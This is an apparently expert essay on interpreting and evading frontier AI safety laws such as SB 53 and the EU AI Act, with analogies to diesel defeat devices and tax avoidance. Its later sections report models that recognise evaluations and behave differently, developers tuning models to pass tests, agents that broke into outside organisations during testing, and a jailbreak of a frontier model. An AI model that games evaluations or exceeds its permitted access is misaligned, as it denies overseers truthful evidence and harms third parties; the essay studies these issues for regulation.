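OpenAI could argue that it knows better than anyone what it meant. American courts accept a version of that argument from government agencies, and the Supreme Court set limits on it in *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019). James Kisor, a Vietnam veteran, wanted disability benefits backdated to his first claim in 1982. The Department of Veterans Affairs refused because of how it read the word "relevant" in its own regulation, and an appeals court deferred to that reading.

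All nine Justices voted to send the case back. Five of them kept the practice of deferring to agencies about their own rules, but Justice Elena Kagan's opinion narrowed it. A judge must first use every ordinary tool of interpretation and find the rule still genuinely ambiguous. The agency's reading must then be reasonable, represent its official position, draw on its expertise, and reflect fair and considered judgment rather than a convenient position for a lawsuit. The appeals court later decided that the regulation had only one reasonable meaning, and it ruled against Kisor without deferring to the agency.

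OpenAI would meet some of these conditions, because it has the technical expertise and published its interpretation in an official document. It would struggle to show considered judgment, because it announced the interpretation with the first model for which the sentence mattered.

Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original safety policy, as saying that binding commitments created "enormous" pressure to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities. Karnofsky did not believe this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. The article presents the Midas Project's own case, but Karnofsky was speaking from inside Anthropic about its own policy.

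A more basic difference is that California's legislature let developers write their frameworks but gave them no power to judge whether they had complied. Courts defer to agencies partly because they presume that when Congress gives an agency power to make rules, it also wants the agency to resolve gaps in them. Justice Antonin Scalia warned that agencies would write vaguely if courts let them decide later what they had meant. Kagan replied that there was hardly any evidence of this and that agencies want clear rules so that people will obey them. Her reply doesn't help a developer, because the developer has to obey the rules it writes.

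OpenAI's understanding can still count as evidence. A draft or a meeting record from April 2025 showing that the authors wanted autonomy to be a condition would be much more persuasive than a note from February 2026.

### Whether the note could excuse the release

The disputed sentence concerns internal deployment, which began before OpenAI released the model and published the note, so the note may have come too late to clarify the framework. OpenAI published both on the same day, and wrote that it had started monitoring internally deployed models "such as GPT-5.3-Codex" five months before. A court would therefore need to know when the company's own use of the model became large-scale, and whether that use continued after SB 53 took effect on January 1.

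If the note only explains what the sentence always meant, it doesn't need to apply retroactively, but it is only OpenAI's side of the argument. If the note changes the sentence, the Act's procedure for modifying a framework applies, and a note near the end of a report on one model is not a modified framework. Nothing in the Act lets a modification excuse earlier conduct either, and if it did, a company could break any promise and amend it afterwards.

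Because of the 30-day period, a developer could change its framework internally, act on the change the next day and publish the new version weeks later. It should then have to produce a dated record showing that it adopted the change before acting on it. This would not fit OpenAI's account, because OpenAI described its note as a clarification rather than a change.

### The advantage of promising less

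A developer can breach SB 53 by leaving out a specific safeguard it promised, but if it promised only "appropriate" safeguards, the Attorney General would find a breach much harder to show. *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* harshly criticizes OpenAI's conduct but acknowledges that enforcing the law in this case would punish the company for making good commitments and for being honest that it hadn't met them.

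Even the Preparedness Framework leaves OpenAI a good deal of discretion. In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Daniell and colleagues (2025) examined which actions its wording requires, encourages or merely allows, and reached the conclusion in their title. Their view has support in the text. OpenAI's leaders can reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, and the company may, under certain conditions, reduce its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection.

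Still, outsiders can check a company's conduct against its more definite commitments. In July 2026, after the Hugging Face breach, the founder of the Midas Project argued that on "a plain reading" OpenAI's model had reached the Critical level, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026). OpenAI had committed to halting further development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards.

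By then OpenAI had moved its legal commitments to the *Frontier Governance Framework*. Published in May 2026, the document states that it is the company's framework under SB 53. Its second cyber tier closely follows the old definition of High but has no accompanying list of required safeguards. Instead, OpenAI commits to applying "appropriate safety mitigations" and to not deploying a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the "foundation" of its approach, including practices beyond what the law requires.

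That separation makes the older promises harder to enforce under SB 53. The new document isn't weaker in every respect, though, because it refers to the Act's thresholds of 50 deaths and one billion dollars, while the Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of casualties. According to Gallagher, Anthropic had already made a similar separation just before SB 53 took effect, when it published a thinner compliance document alongside its detailed voluntary policy.

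The Act limits how little a company can promise. A framework that described no thresholds or mitigations would not comply, and the Attorney General could sue over that alone. The ban on misleading statements also covers anything a developer says about managing catastrophic risk, including in a voluntary policy. But a company that does exactly what a modest framework describes has complied. A judge could make the modest framework more demanding by using the voluntary policy to decide what "appropriate" means, though companies might then stop publishing voluntary policies.

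### Plans that a regulator approves

Other industries have long written their own safety plans. Cary Coglianese and David Lazer argued in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003) that this approach suits cases where risks differ greatly between firms and officials can't easily measure results. Both conditions apply to frontier AI, where a year without a catastrophe is little evidence of how well a company managed the risk.

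But in many of these industries, an official has to approve the plan. The operator of an American underground coal mine writes a ventilation plan for that mine, and the federal mine safety agency must approve it before it takes effect. In *Zeigler Coal Co. v. Kleppe* (1976), the D.C. Circuit held that the government can enforce an approved plan much as it enforces a safety standard. If the wording is ambiguous, the commission that hears these cases can look for what both sides understood in the plan's history and in how the agency has consistently enforced it. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, the drafting record would contain only OpenAI's understanding.

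Regulators can also approve plans carelessly. Before the Deepwater Horizon disaster in 2010, US federal regulators approved a BP plan for oil spills in the Gulf of Mexico that listed walruses, which don't live in the Gulf, among the wildlife to protect. The plan also listed a scientist who had died in 2005 as an expert contact. An official who approves a weak plan gives the company a defence, because it can say the government agreed the plan was good enough.

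California could get some of the benefit without approving anything. The Attorney General could write to a developer soon after it publishes a framework, ask what the unclear sentences mean, and keep the answers. If OpenAI had answered such a letter in January 2026, the state would have had the company's reading of the misalignment sentence before the company needed that reading to defend a release.

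## Recognising compliance that defeats a rule's purpose

A developer can keep every promise in its framework and obey every word of the statute, yet still leave the state without the information or precautions the legislature wanted. The sociologist of law Doreen McBarnet called this creative compliance. She and Christopher Whelan studied British companies that wanted to borrow money without showing the debt in their accounts. The law made a parent company include its subsidiaries' debts, so lawyers designed firms that the parent controlled but that fell just outside the legal definition of a subsidiary. *A Is for Adaptive*, a book chapter on how employees treat workplace rules, similarly describes employees who follow the letter of a rule while ignoring its spirit.

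Creative compliance is different from honest disagreement about what a rule means, as in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, where OpenAI and its critics read the same sentence differently. A creative complier usually knows where the regulator draws the line and arranges its affairs to stay on the right side of it.

Compliance that defeats a rule's purpose also differs from fraud, which depends on hiding or falsifying facts. Enron engaged in both such compliance and fraud. American accounting practice let a company leave a partnership's debts off its books if outsiders supplied at least 3 percent of the partnership's capital, and Enron designed partnerships to meet that minimum. In one of them, Chewco, another Enron partnership had put up cash to back part of the outsiders' stake. Chewco therefore failed the test, and Enron's published accounts were false.

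Creative compliance is harder to challenge when the harm a rule targets has never happened. Suppose a developer trains a model just below a threshold, and the model causes no known harm in its first year. The developer will say that the duties it avoided were unnecessary, though that year proves little about how safe the model was. Nobody can point to a harm that the evasion allowed, so a court needs another way to measure what the public lost. It can ask what would have existed without the manoeuvre, such as a transparency report, an incident report or a test result. The public loses these even if no disaster follows, and the loss matters under SB 53 because one of the Act's aims is to give officials evidence.

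### The car that knew it was in a laboratory

Diesel regulators had an easier task, because anyone with the right equipment can measure what comes out of an exhaust pipe. An EU regulation of 2007 requires new cars to pass an emissions test and bans "defeat devices". A defeat device senses temperature, speed or "any other parameter" to adjust the emission controls, and makes them less effective in conditions drivers can reasonably expect in normal use.

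Volkswagen's engines could reduce nitrogen oxides, which harm people's health, by feeding some exhaust gas back into the engine. This tends to increase fuel use and soot. The laboratory test followed a fixed driving pattern, so the company's software could recognise it. While the car kept to the pattern, the software recirculated plenty of exhaust gas. When the driver departed from it, typically within seconds, the software switched to a second mode that recirculated less gas and polluted more.

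Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring emissions on real roads, and the EPA accused Volkswagen in September 2015. The company admitted that about 11 million vehicles had the software, according to Courthouse News, and Bloomberg reported in *Volkswagen Loses EU Top Court Ruling in Diesel Scandal* (2020) that the scandal had cost Volkswagen more than €30 billion. Volkswagen had hidden the switch from regulators, so this was fraud as well as evasion, and the company pleaded guilty to conspiring to defraud the United States.

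The EU's Court of Justice first interpreted the ban on defeat devices in case C-693/18, on December 17, 2020. French prosecutors were pursuing an unnamed manufacturer whose cars emitted up to 3.6 times the nitrogen oxides recorded at approval. An expert estimated that if exhaust gas recirculation had worked in real traffic as it did in the test, the cars would have emitted about half as much nitrogen oxides but about 5 percent more of some other pollutants.

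The Court of Justice of the European Union held in 2020 that software is a defeat device if it detects the approval test and improves the emission controls in order to pass, even if the controls occasionally work that well on the road too. The court repeated this in an order, *CLCV and Others* (2021).

The manufacturer relied on an exception for devices needed to protect the engine "against damage or accident" and to operate the vehicle safely, since recirculated exhaust gas gradually clogs an engine. The judges replied that clogging and ageing are foreseeable parts of normal use, and the exception covers only sudden damage that creates a specific hazard while someone is driving. Any wider reading would have left little of the ban, because every diesel engine ages. The law firm Sidley's *European Court of Justice Ruling on Defeat Devices in Diesel Vehicles* (2021) describes the result as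 a broad definition with a limited exception.

### When the repair is the next problem

Volkswagen then updated its software, and the update was also challenged in court. In one Austrian buyer's van, the new software cleaned the exhaust fully only when the temperature was between 15 and 33 °C and the van was below 1,000 metres. Engineers call this temperature range a thermal window. The dealer argued that every manufacturer of comparable diesels used one, that the German approval authority had accepted it, and that the sensor measured air inside the engine, so the lower limit corresponded to about 10 °C outdoors.

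This is closer to McBarnet's subject than the original switch, because the authority knew about the window and allowed it. In *GSMB Invest* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union still treated the window as a defeat device. It interpreted "normal use" as real driving conditions in the EU, where cold days and mountain roads are ordinary. It added that a device that operates for most of the year cannot qualify for the exception, because the exception would then apply more often than the ban. A manufacturer also can't claim to need a device merely because the alternative is expensive. Later in 2022 the court ruled that environmental associations must be able to challenge such approvals, according to its press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-873/19* (2022).

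The English judge Lady Justice Cockerill (2026) has since read the same definition more narrowly in *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and Others*, a ruling on legal issues in claims by about 1.6 million diesel owners. She held that a defeat device must have the purpose of making the emission controls work better when it senses a test, so worse performance on the road is not enough. According to the High Court's official summary, *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026), both sides agreed that the emission limits themselves applied only in the test.

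After Brexit, English courts don't have to follow the European court's 2022 ruling, and Cockerill found that it rested partly on a mistaken account of a cold-start requirement. She also had months of engineering evidence that the European judges had lacked. *Judgment handed down in the Pan-NOx emissions litigation* (2026), from Fountain Court, whose barristers represented some of the manufacturers, stresses this point.

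Even her narrow test covered two devices. A Mercedes cooling function ran on a timer that lasted slightly longer than the laboratory test. A Peugeot-Citroën fuel-injection mode matched the fastest part of the laboratory test but ran for one second in a road test. Leigh Day (2026), solicitors for the claimants, count three of the 20 sample vehicles as having prohibited devices. According to Mr Justice Constable (2026) in *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and Others*, the claimants believe the wider reading would have raised that number to 12, and they are seeking permission to appeal.

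The European reading gives more weight to what a device does in normal use, and the English reading to why it is there. Both have drawbacks. Cockerill pointed out that on the claimants' argument, a tiny, momentary reduction at −10 °C would make a car illegal. But under her reading, a manufacturer whose controls are weak in ordinary weather may escape if nobody can show that it designed them around the test.

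### A company that lasted six days

The diesel rule expressly banned evasion, but the judges in the best-known American tax case on the subject had no such clause to apply. Evelyn Gregory owned a company, United Mortgage, which held 1,000 shares in another firm. If United Mortgage had sold the shares and passed her the money, she would have owed tax on a dividend. Freeman Law's *Gregory v. Helvering* recounts that on September 18, 1928, she had United Mortgage form a new company called Averill and, three days later, United Mortgage transferred the shares to it. Averill dissolved on September 24 and handed the shares to Gregory, who sold them at once and reported a capital gain, which was taxed less.

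In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), every step of the taxpayer's transaction matched the statute's definition of a "reorganization", which required only a transfer of assets to a company that the original shareholders controlled immediately afterwards. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted that people may lawfully arrange their affairs to reduce their taxes. Gregory lost because Averill, the company that received the assets, had done no other business and was never meant to. Congress used "reorganization" to mean something companies do for business reasons, and this transaction was a way of delivering shares to Gregory.

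Gregory's motive did not decide the case. If she had kept Averill running as a real business, she could have saved the tax even while admitting that this was her aim. The Justices could recognise a sham because they knew what a real reorganisation looks like. AI training is newer and changes quickly, so a judge will find it harder to identify arrangements that engineers would choose only to avoid a duty.

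### Getting under a compute threshold

The simplest way to avoid the American state laws is to stop training at 9.9 × 10^25 operations, just below the threshold of 10^26. A court should not stretch the law to cover that model. The legislature chose a number so that developers could plan around it, and a judge who treated 9.9 × 10^25 as 10^26 would have to explain why a model trained with 9.5 × 10^25 should not be covered too.

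The bigger problem is that a compute threshold gets easier to stay under as training becomes more efficient. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* reports that training efficiency has often doubled every 16 months. At that rate, a developer could match a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations in January 2026 with half as many in May 2027 and a quarter as many in September 2028.

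Designation by a regulator is the right answer here, because the provider learns about its duties before it can breach them. The European Commission has this power, but California doesn't. California's second criterion, a revenue test, only reduces the number of companies with the heavier duties. A useful second criterion would cover models that either reach a stated level of capability or exceed the compute threshold.

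Splitting the work is a different matter. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model needs 1.1 × 10^26 operations in total:

| | One company does all the training | Two affiliates share it |
|---|---|---|
| First training run | 9 × 10^25 by company A | 9 × 10^25 by company A |
| Further training | 2 × 10^25 by company A | 2 × 10^25 by company B |
| Total for the model | 1.1 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^26 |
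| Most that either company used | 1.1 × 10^26 | 9 × 10^25 |

SB 53 counts the computing power used in later training as well as in the original run, so the model is a frontier model in both columns. But the Act defines a frontier developer as a person who trained such a model and used, or intends to use, the threshold amount of computing power to train it. On a literal reading, the second column has a frontier model but no frontier developer. The Act combines affiliates' revenue but not their computing power, and a textualist might treat the difference as deliberate.

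A purposive reading like the one in *Gregory* fits this case well. If company B exists only to perform the last 2 × 10^25 operations, a court could hold that A trained the model and used B as its instrument. That reasoning would not apply if B were an independent business adapting A's model for its own customers, because the arrangement would not be a pretence.

Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the change uses more than a third of the original training computation. For A's model of 9 × 10^25, a third is 3 × 10^25, so B's addition would not give B those duties. A chain of companies could add much more training. If B added 2.9 × 10^25, and a company C then treated B's version as the original, C could add 3.9 × 10^25. The model would then have had 76 percent more training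 than A gave it, without B or C passing a third. A can't do the same, because the guidelines treat further training by the original provider, or on its behalf, as part of the same model.

Computation is also a poor measure of what a modification does. Someone can make a model stop refusing dangerous requests with a tiny fraction of the computation used to train it. The Commission calls the one-third figure indicative, so the Commission has room to add a second criterion. It could adapt the EU judges' 2023 test for altered breeding techniques and ask whether a modification is likely to produce abilities or risks of a different kind.

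Distillation may be the widest gap. A developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher", and the student acquires much of the teacher's ability with far less computation. SB 53 counts the computation used to further train a preceding model, but the student is arguably a new model. A company could therefore keep the teacher for internal use and sell the student without publishing a frontier transparency report. The EU Act's recitals count the computation used to generate synthetic training data, which covers producing the teacher's outputs but does not clearly cover training the teacher.

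New York's original RAISE Act specifically covered models that developers distilled from a frontier model at a cost of more than $5 million, but the legislature dropped that clause when it adopted California's definition. A court would struggle to restore it by interpretation, so closing the gap requires a new anti-circumvention clause.

### Avoiding the event that starts a duty

Some duties apply only once a developer takes a certain step, which gives it a reason to avoid that step. SB 53 requires a transparency report when a developer deploys a new frontier model, meaning that it makes the model available to outsiders. A company can use its strongest model for its own research for months without publishing a report. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) expect that internal models will usually be more capable than public ones and may have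 fewer safeguards.

A judge can't reasonably read "deploy" to mean "use", especially since the legislature dealt with internal use separately through frameworks and quarterly summaries. If those prove inadequate, legislators should also require the fuller report for internal use above a certain scale.

The quarterly summaries cover "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, so a developer that makes no assessment may have nothing to send. Arnold and Llerena warn that companies have an incentive to skip assessments, or do them less rigorously, when a duty depends on an assessment with no required minimum content.

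Purposive reading is more useful here than with the word "deploy". The framework must describe how the developer assesses internal risk, and a company whose approach is never to look has not described an assessment. Similarly, American criminal courts treat a defendant who deliberately avoids confirming a fact as knowing it. But a court can't easily tell a weak assessment from a strong one without a standard, so the longer-term answer is for legislators to set minimum contents and dates.

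More paperwork would not necessarily help. Reason Foundation worries that the quarterly summaries could become a formality even when companies file them on time. Many American laws reduce a company's liability if it has internal compliance structures, but Krawiec, in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, found little evidence that these structures deter misconduct. A regulator that counts assessments without reading them would likewise give developers credit for producing them, whatever they contain.

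### Whether a recognised test counts

A developer that knows which questions an evaluator will ask can train its model to refuse those questions and little else. The model then passes the evaluation but still helps users who word the same requests differently. This is the nearest equivalent to Volkswagen's switch. From 2017 the EU addressed the problem in cars by requiring new types of car to pass an emissions test on real roads as well as in the laboratory. AI evaluators can similarly keep some questions secret, change them often, and compare test results with records of ordinary use.

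A model may also recognise a test without being trained to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so tests could miss dangerous capabilities.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires evaluation with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing "with a view to identifying and mitigating systemic risks". A provider that trained its model to spot tests would plainly not be testing with that aim. The same is probably true of a provider that saw signs in the model's records that it had recognised a test, but filed the good result anyway. If that provider had instead disguised its tests as ordinary work, looked for differences in behaviour and reported the doubts that remained, it would have a good claim to have complied, even though the pass proved little.

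The English test for defeat devices would excuse too much here because it requires a purpose, and the model may behave this way without anyone having intended it. The European emphasis on normal use better suits a duty to evaluate, which exists to find out how the model will behave outside the laboratory. This approach need not be harsh on innocent providers, because the AI Act allows fines only for intentional or negligent conduct.

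SB 53 contains no general duty to run particular tests, so a dispute in California would be about whether the developer described its tests honestly. The statement "The model passed our biological weapons evaluation" may be literally true but materially misleading if the developer omits that the model seemed to detect the test. A failed test is stronger evidence than a pass, because if a model helps with a weapon even after detecting the test, there is little reason to expect it to be safer when a customer uses it.

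### What has happened so far

No court or regulator appears to have found that a developer used any of these methods to escape a frontier AI statute. Companies keep stronger models for internal use, and an unreleased OpenAI model took part in the Hugging Face breach, but that doesn't show anyone held the model back to avoid a report.

Conduct that looks like evasion will often have an innocent explanation. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with less computation than GPT-4.5, apparently because additional training after the main run had become a better use of resources. An outsider who saw only that the total had fallen might have suspected a plan to get under a threshold.

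A clear example of tuning for a test comes from marketing. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 model in LMArena, a public ranking in which people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. Meta had optimised this version for conversation and released a different one for download. It had labelled the entry experimental, but LMArena said the company should have made the difference clearer. No safety law applied, but a similar substitution in a safety evaluation would give regulators a score for a different model from the one people use.

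### Punishing a company that obeyed the words

Developers can raise the serious objection that penalising them for being too clever denies them fair notice if they stayed behind the line the law set. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in 1930 that a legal line means "you intentionally may go as close to it as you can". Rubin, writing about the ethics of legal advice, thinks it goes too far to say that a good lawyer must follow a law's spirit as well as its letter, but accepts that creative interpretation has limits.

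People can also easily claim to be following a law's spirit. Meers et al. (2023) studied people in Britain who broke the 2020 lockdown rules and found that they defended themselves by saying they had kept to the rules' purpose. Officials can be just as self-serving when they decide what a statute was for.

Holmes's point is right about a developer that stops training its model at 9.9 × 10^25, because the threshold allows that. It is weaker for a company that creates an affiliate to hold the last fifth of a training run. That company knows where the line is, and its emails may show that it expected trouble. As in *Gregory*, the dispute is about whether it really stayed behind the line.

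A court can also enforce a duty without punishing anyone for past conduct. Gregory had to pay the tax she would have owed on a dividend. A judge could likewise order a developer to publish the missing report and reserve penalties for the next company that tries the same thing. The case for leniency is strongest when officials approved the arrangement, as the German authority had with the thermal window. *GSMB Invest* concerned a buyer who wanted to cancel a purchase, so the judges could reject the approved device without deciding whether anyone deserved a fine.

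Legislators can give better notice than judges. In 2010 the US Congress wrote a version of *Gregory* into the tax code. A transaction covered by the rule must now meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position apart from the tax, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose besides saving tax. The penalty is 20 percent of the unpaid tax if the taxpayer disclosed the relevant facts, and 40 percent otherwise. A frontier AI statute could apply a similar test and penalties to training arrangements that end just below a threshold. A developer with a sound engineering reason for such an arrangement would lose little by explaining it to the state beforehand, and the explanation would give officials some of the evidence they would otherwise miss.

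## Working out who has the final say on meaning

A judge will usually have the final say on what a frontier AI statute means in a dispute. The first person to interpret it will usually be an employee of the developer, who has to decide whether an event is a critical safety incident before any official hears of it. The text of SB 53 in AGORA requires a report to include "the reasons the incident qualifies", so the company sends the state a legal argument along with the facts. Officials then form their own view, and how much it counts depends on whether the legislature let them make rules, bring lawsuits or only give advice.

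### From the company's lawyer to the highest court

Only California's Attorney General can seek the civil penalty under SB 53, and so interprets the law by choosing whom to sue. The Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports but can make rules only for recognising an equivalent federal reporting scheme. If a developer opts into such a scheme, following the federal rules satisfies its state reporting duty and breaking them violates SB 53. A federal agency's reading of those rules could therefore decide a California case. The Department of Technology only advises the legislature, and its first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027.

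The California Supreme Court has the final say on what SB 53 means. The U.S. Supreme Court could strike the Act down under the federal Constitution, but it would have to accept the state court's interpretation.

Each state's highest court has the final say on what the state's law means. New York's new financial-services office can make binding rules, and it may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements", according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. In Illinois, as in California, the Attorney General interprets most duties by enforcing them. The Illinois emergency agency's reading binds developers only as far as the Act authorises the agency to make rules. The yearly audit opinions won't bind a court, but the auditors will have seen more of a developer's work than most other outsiders.

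In Europe, only the Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models, and it delegates the work to its AI Office, as Orrick (2024) explains. The Commission can bind providers through delegated acts, such as one setting a new compute threshold, and decisions addressed to a single company. Its guidelines only explain how it reads the Act. A company can challenge a binding decision in the EU's General Court and then appeal on points of law to the Court of Justice.

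### Deference on law and deference on science

Deference is the weight a court gives to an agency's reading of a law or to its technical judgment. American federal courts now treat the two very differently.

*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) concerned a fisheries law that let the government put observers on fishing vessels but did not clearly state who should pay for those on Atlantic herring boats. The agency decided that the owners should. Lower courts upheld its decision under *Chevron* (1984), which required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, and Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that judges must use their "independent judgment" about what a statute means. They may still learn from an agency's view, particularly if the agency has held it consistently since the law was new. Congress can also leave a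 decision to an agency, and the court then checks only that the agency stayed within its limits and reasoned properly.

In her dissent, Justice Elena Kagan listed "What rules are going to constrain the development of A.I.?" among the questions she expected judges to take over.

In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld an agency's prediction about events that had never happened. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that long-lived reactor waste would not escape from a sealed burial site, though no such site existed. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that when an agency makes predictions "at the frontiers of science", a court "must generally be at its most deferential".

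O'Connor gave reasons beyond the Commission's expertise for accepting its assumption. She noted that the Commission had openly acknowledged the uncertainty, used the assumption for a limited purpose, and offset it with pessimistic assumptions elsewhere. The United States still has no permanent store for this waste, so nobody has been able to check the prediction.

The Court returned to the subject in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), about a planned 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. The D.C. Circuit had ruled that the environmental report, which ran to more than 3,600 pages, contained too little about the extra drilling and refining the line would encourage. All eight Justices who took part disagreed. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for five of them, kept the rule from *Loper Bright* that judges interpret statutes independently, but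 told judges to respect an agency's factual and practical choices within "a broad zone of reasonableness". Because the case was about how thoroughly an agency must study a project, it gives less support to an agency that wants deference when it bans a product or fines a company.

### "Is this risk material?"

Suppose Congress copied SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk into a federal law. An agency then finds a 1-in-2,000 chance each year that a certain model will contribute to an attack killing 100 people, and calls the risk "material". (The figures are invented.) The finding combines a prediction with an interpretation, and a federal court should review each in its own way:

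| What the agency decided | Type of question | What the court does |
|---|---|---|
| The chance is about 1 in 2,000 | Scientific prediction | Accepts a reasonable, explained estimate |
| "Material" includes a chance of 1 in 2,000 | Meaning of the statute | Decides for itself |
| The model supplied a missing step in tests | Fact | Accepts a finding that the evidence supports |
| Supplying one step is a "material" contribution | Mostly meaning of the statute | Decides for itself how much is enough |

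An agency that expects a lawsuit has a reason to combine the first two rows. If it says only that "our experts consider this risk material", a judge can't tell whether the experts estimated a high probability or applied a low threshold. The court should send such a finding back and ask the agency to state the probability and the threshold separately.

Judges can also blur the line between defining a word and evaluating a forecast. If a judge held that a risk is "material" only when something similar has already happened, the ruling would look like a definition but would reject every forecast of an unprecedented disaster. Congress could prevent this by covering any risk that the agency "determines to be material". The agency would then probably choose the threshold, within reason, under the exception Roberts described.

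This deference doesn't help California's Attorney General much, because SB 53 doesn't ask any agency to find that a risk is material. The Attorney General would be one side in a lawsuit, and the developer could cross-examine the Attorney General's expert witnesses and call its own.

### California's rule on official readings

California's courts never adopted *Chevron* in full. Their leading case is *Yamaha Corp. of America v. State Board of Equalization* (1998). Yamaha bought musical instruments without paying tax because it planned to resell them, then gave some away to promote the brand. The tax board said Yamaha owed tax on gifts it had shipped out of the state, and relied on a published summary of its own lawyers' opinions. An appeals court gave that summary the same weight as a formal regulation.

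The California Supreme Court held that this was a mistake. If the legislature has given an agency the power to make a rule, a court asks only whether the rule is within that power and reasonably necessary to carry out the law. An agency's interpretation of a law doesn't have that force, and how persuasive it is depends on the circumstances. It deserves more weight if the subject is technical and involves facts or policy the agency knows well. It also deserves more weight if senior officials considered it carefully, and if the agency adopted it around the time the legislature passed the law and has kept to it since.

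By that measure, the Office of Emergency Services could become quite influential without any new powers, because it reads confidential incident reports that judges never see. If it published careful guidance on "loss of control" after reviewing a few dozen of them, a court would have good reason to give that guidance weight. An interpretation the Attorney General first offered in a complaint would deserve much less.

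New York's courts make a similar distinction. In *Kurcsics v. Merchants Mutual* (1980), the state's highest court said judges should defer to an agency on questions that need its practical knowledge, but not on questions of "pure statutory reading". Courts would give the new office's regulations more weight than its opinions, but could still strike down a rule that contradicted the Act.

### How European judges check the Commission

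The Court of Justice isn't bound by the Commission's guidelines, but under EU case law the Commission itself must normally follow its published guidelines or give a good reason for departing from them. A provider that relied on the guidelines would therefore have a strong argument against a fine, even if the Court later decided that the Commission had misread the Act.

On complex scientific questions, EU judges usually intervene only if an institution has made a manifest error, the standard they applied to the antibiotic ban in *Pfizer*. *Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005) shows how demanding even this limited review can be. The Commission had blocked a merger between a carton maker and a maker of bottling machines because it predicted that the combined company would use its power in one market to dominate the other. The Court of Justice ruled against the Commission, holding that judges must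 check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and complete, and whether it can support the conclusion. It called for particular care because the Commission was predicting events rather than examining past ones.

In *Baltimore Gas*, the American Justices gave an agency more leeway because it was making a prediction, while in *Tetra Laval* the European judges demanded more care for the same reason. The European approach seems safer for frontier AI, provided that judges don't mistake an honest statement of uncertainty for weak evidence. When the Commission fines a provider under the AI Act, European judges can also cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

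### The AI Office's first requests

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to August 24, 2026, three weeks after the Commission's enforcement powers took effect. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. On September 1 the Commission confirmed that it had written to more than 30 companies, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), which describes the letters as a preliminary step before any formal investigation. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, each request must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

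On September 11 a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", according to KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). In October the AI Office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had broken into outside organisations during tests. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the Office judged them insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which relies on a Euronews report. By late November the Commission had also asked the two companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter urging the Commission to use all its powers, up to fines and removal from the market, neither of which it appears to have used yet.

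The requests have exposed a disagreement about what the Act covers. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this covers the incidents. The Commission told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that the duties on systemic risk apply from the start of a model's "large pre-training run until its retirement". Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, told her that there was no clear consensus on how the Office's powers apply to models still in testing. This is a question of law, so EU judges would owe the Commission no deference. But they will rule only if someone brings a case, most likely a company contesting a fine or an order. If the companies keep cooperating, the Commission's interpretation will apply in practice.

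### An export law applied to a chatbot

The American government had already acted without a law written for the problem. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone.

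Commerce relied on two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first comes from a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second comes from a regulation that lets officials require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach foreign military intelligence. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* quotes an export-control expert who said Commerce had never used the first power.

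The fear was that foreign agencies would use the models for cyberattacks. Someone had found a jailbreak, a way round Fable 5's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the two accounts of it. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon possible and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the jailbreak revealed a few minor flaws that the government already knew about and that other companies' public models could also find.

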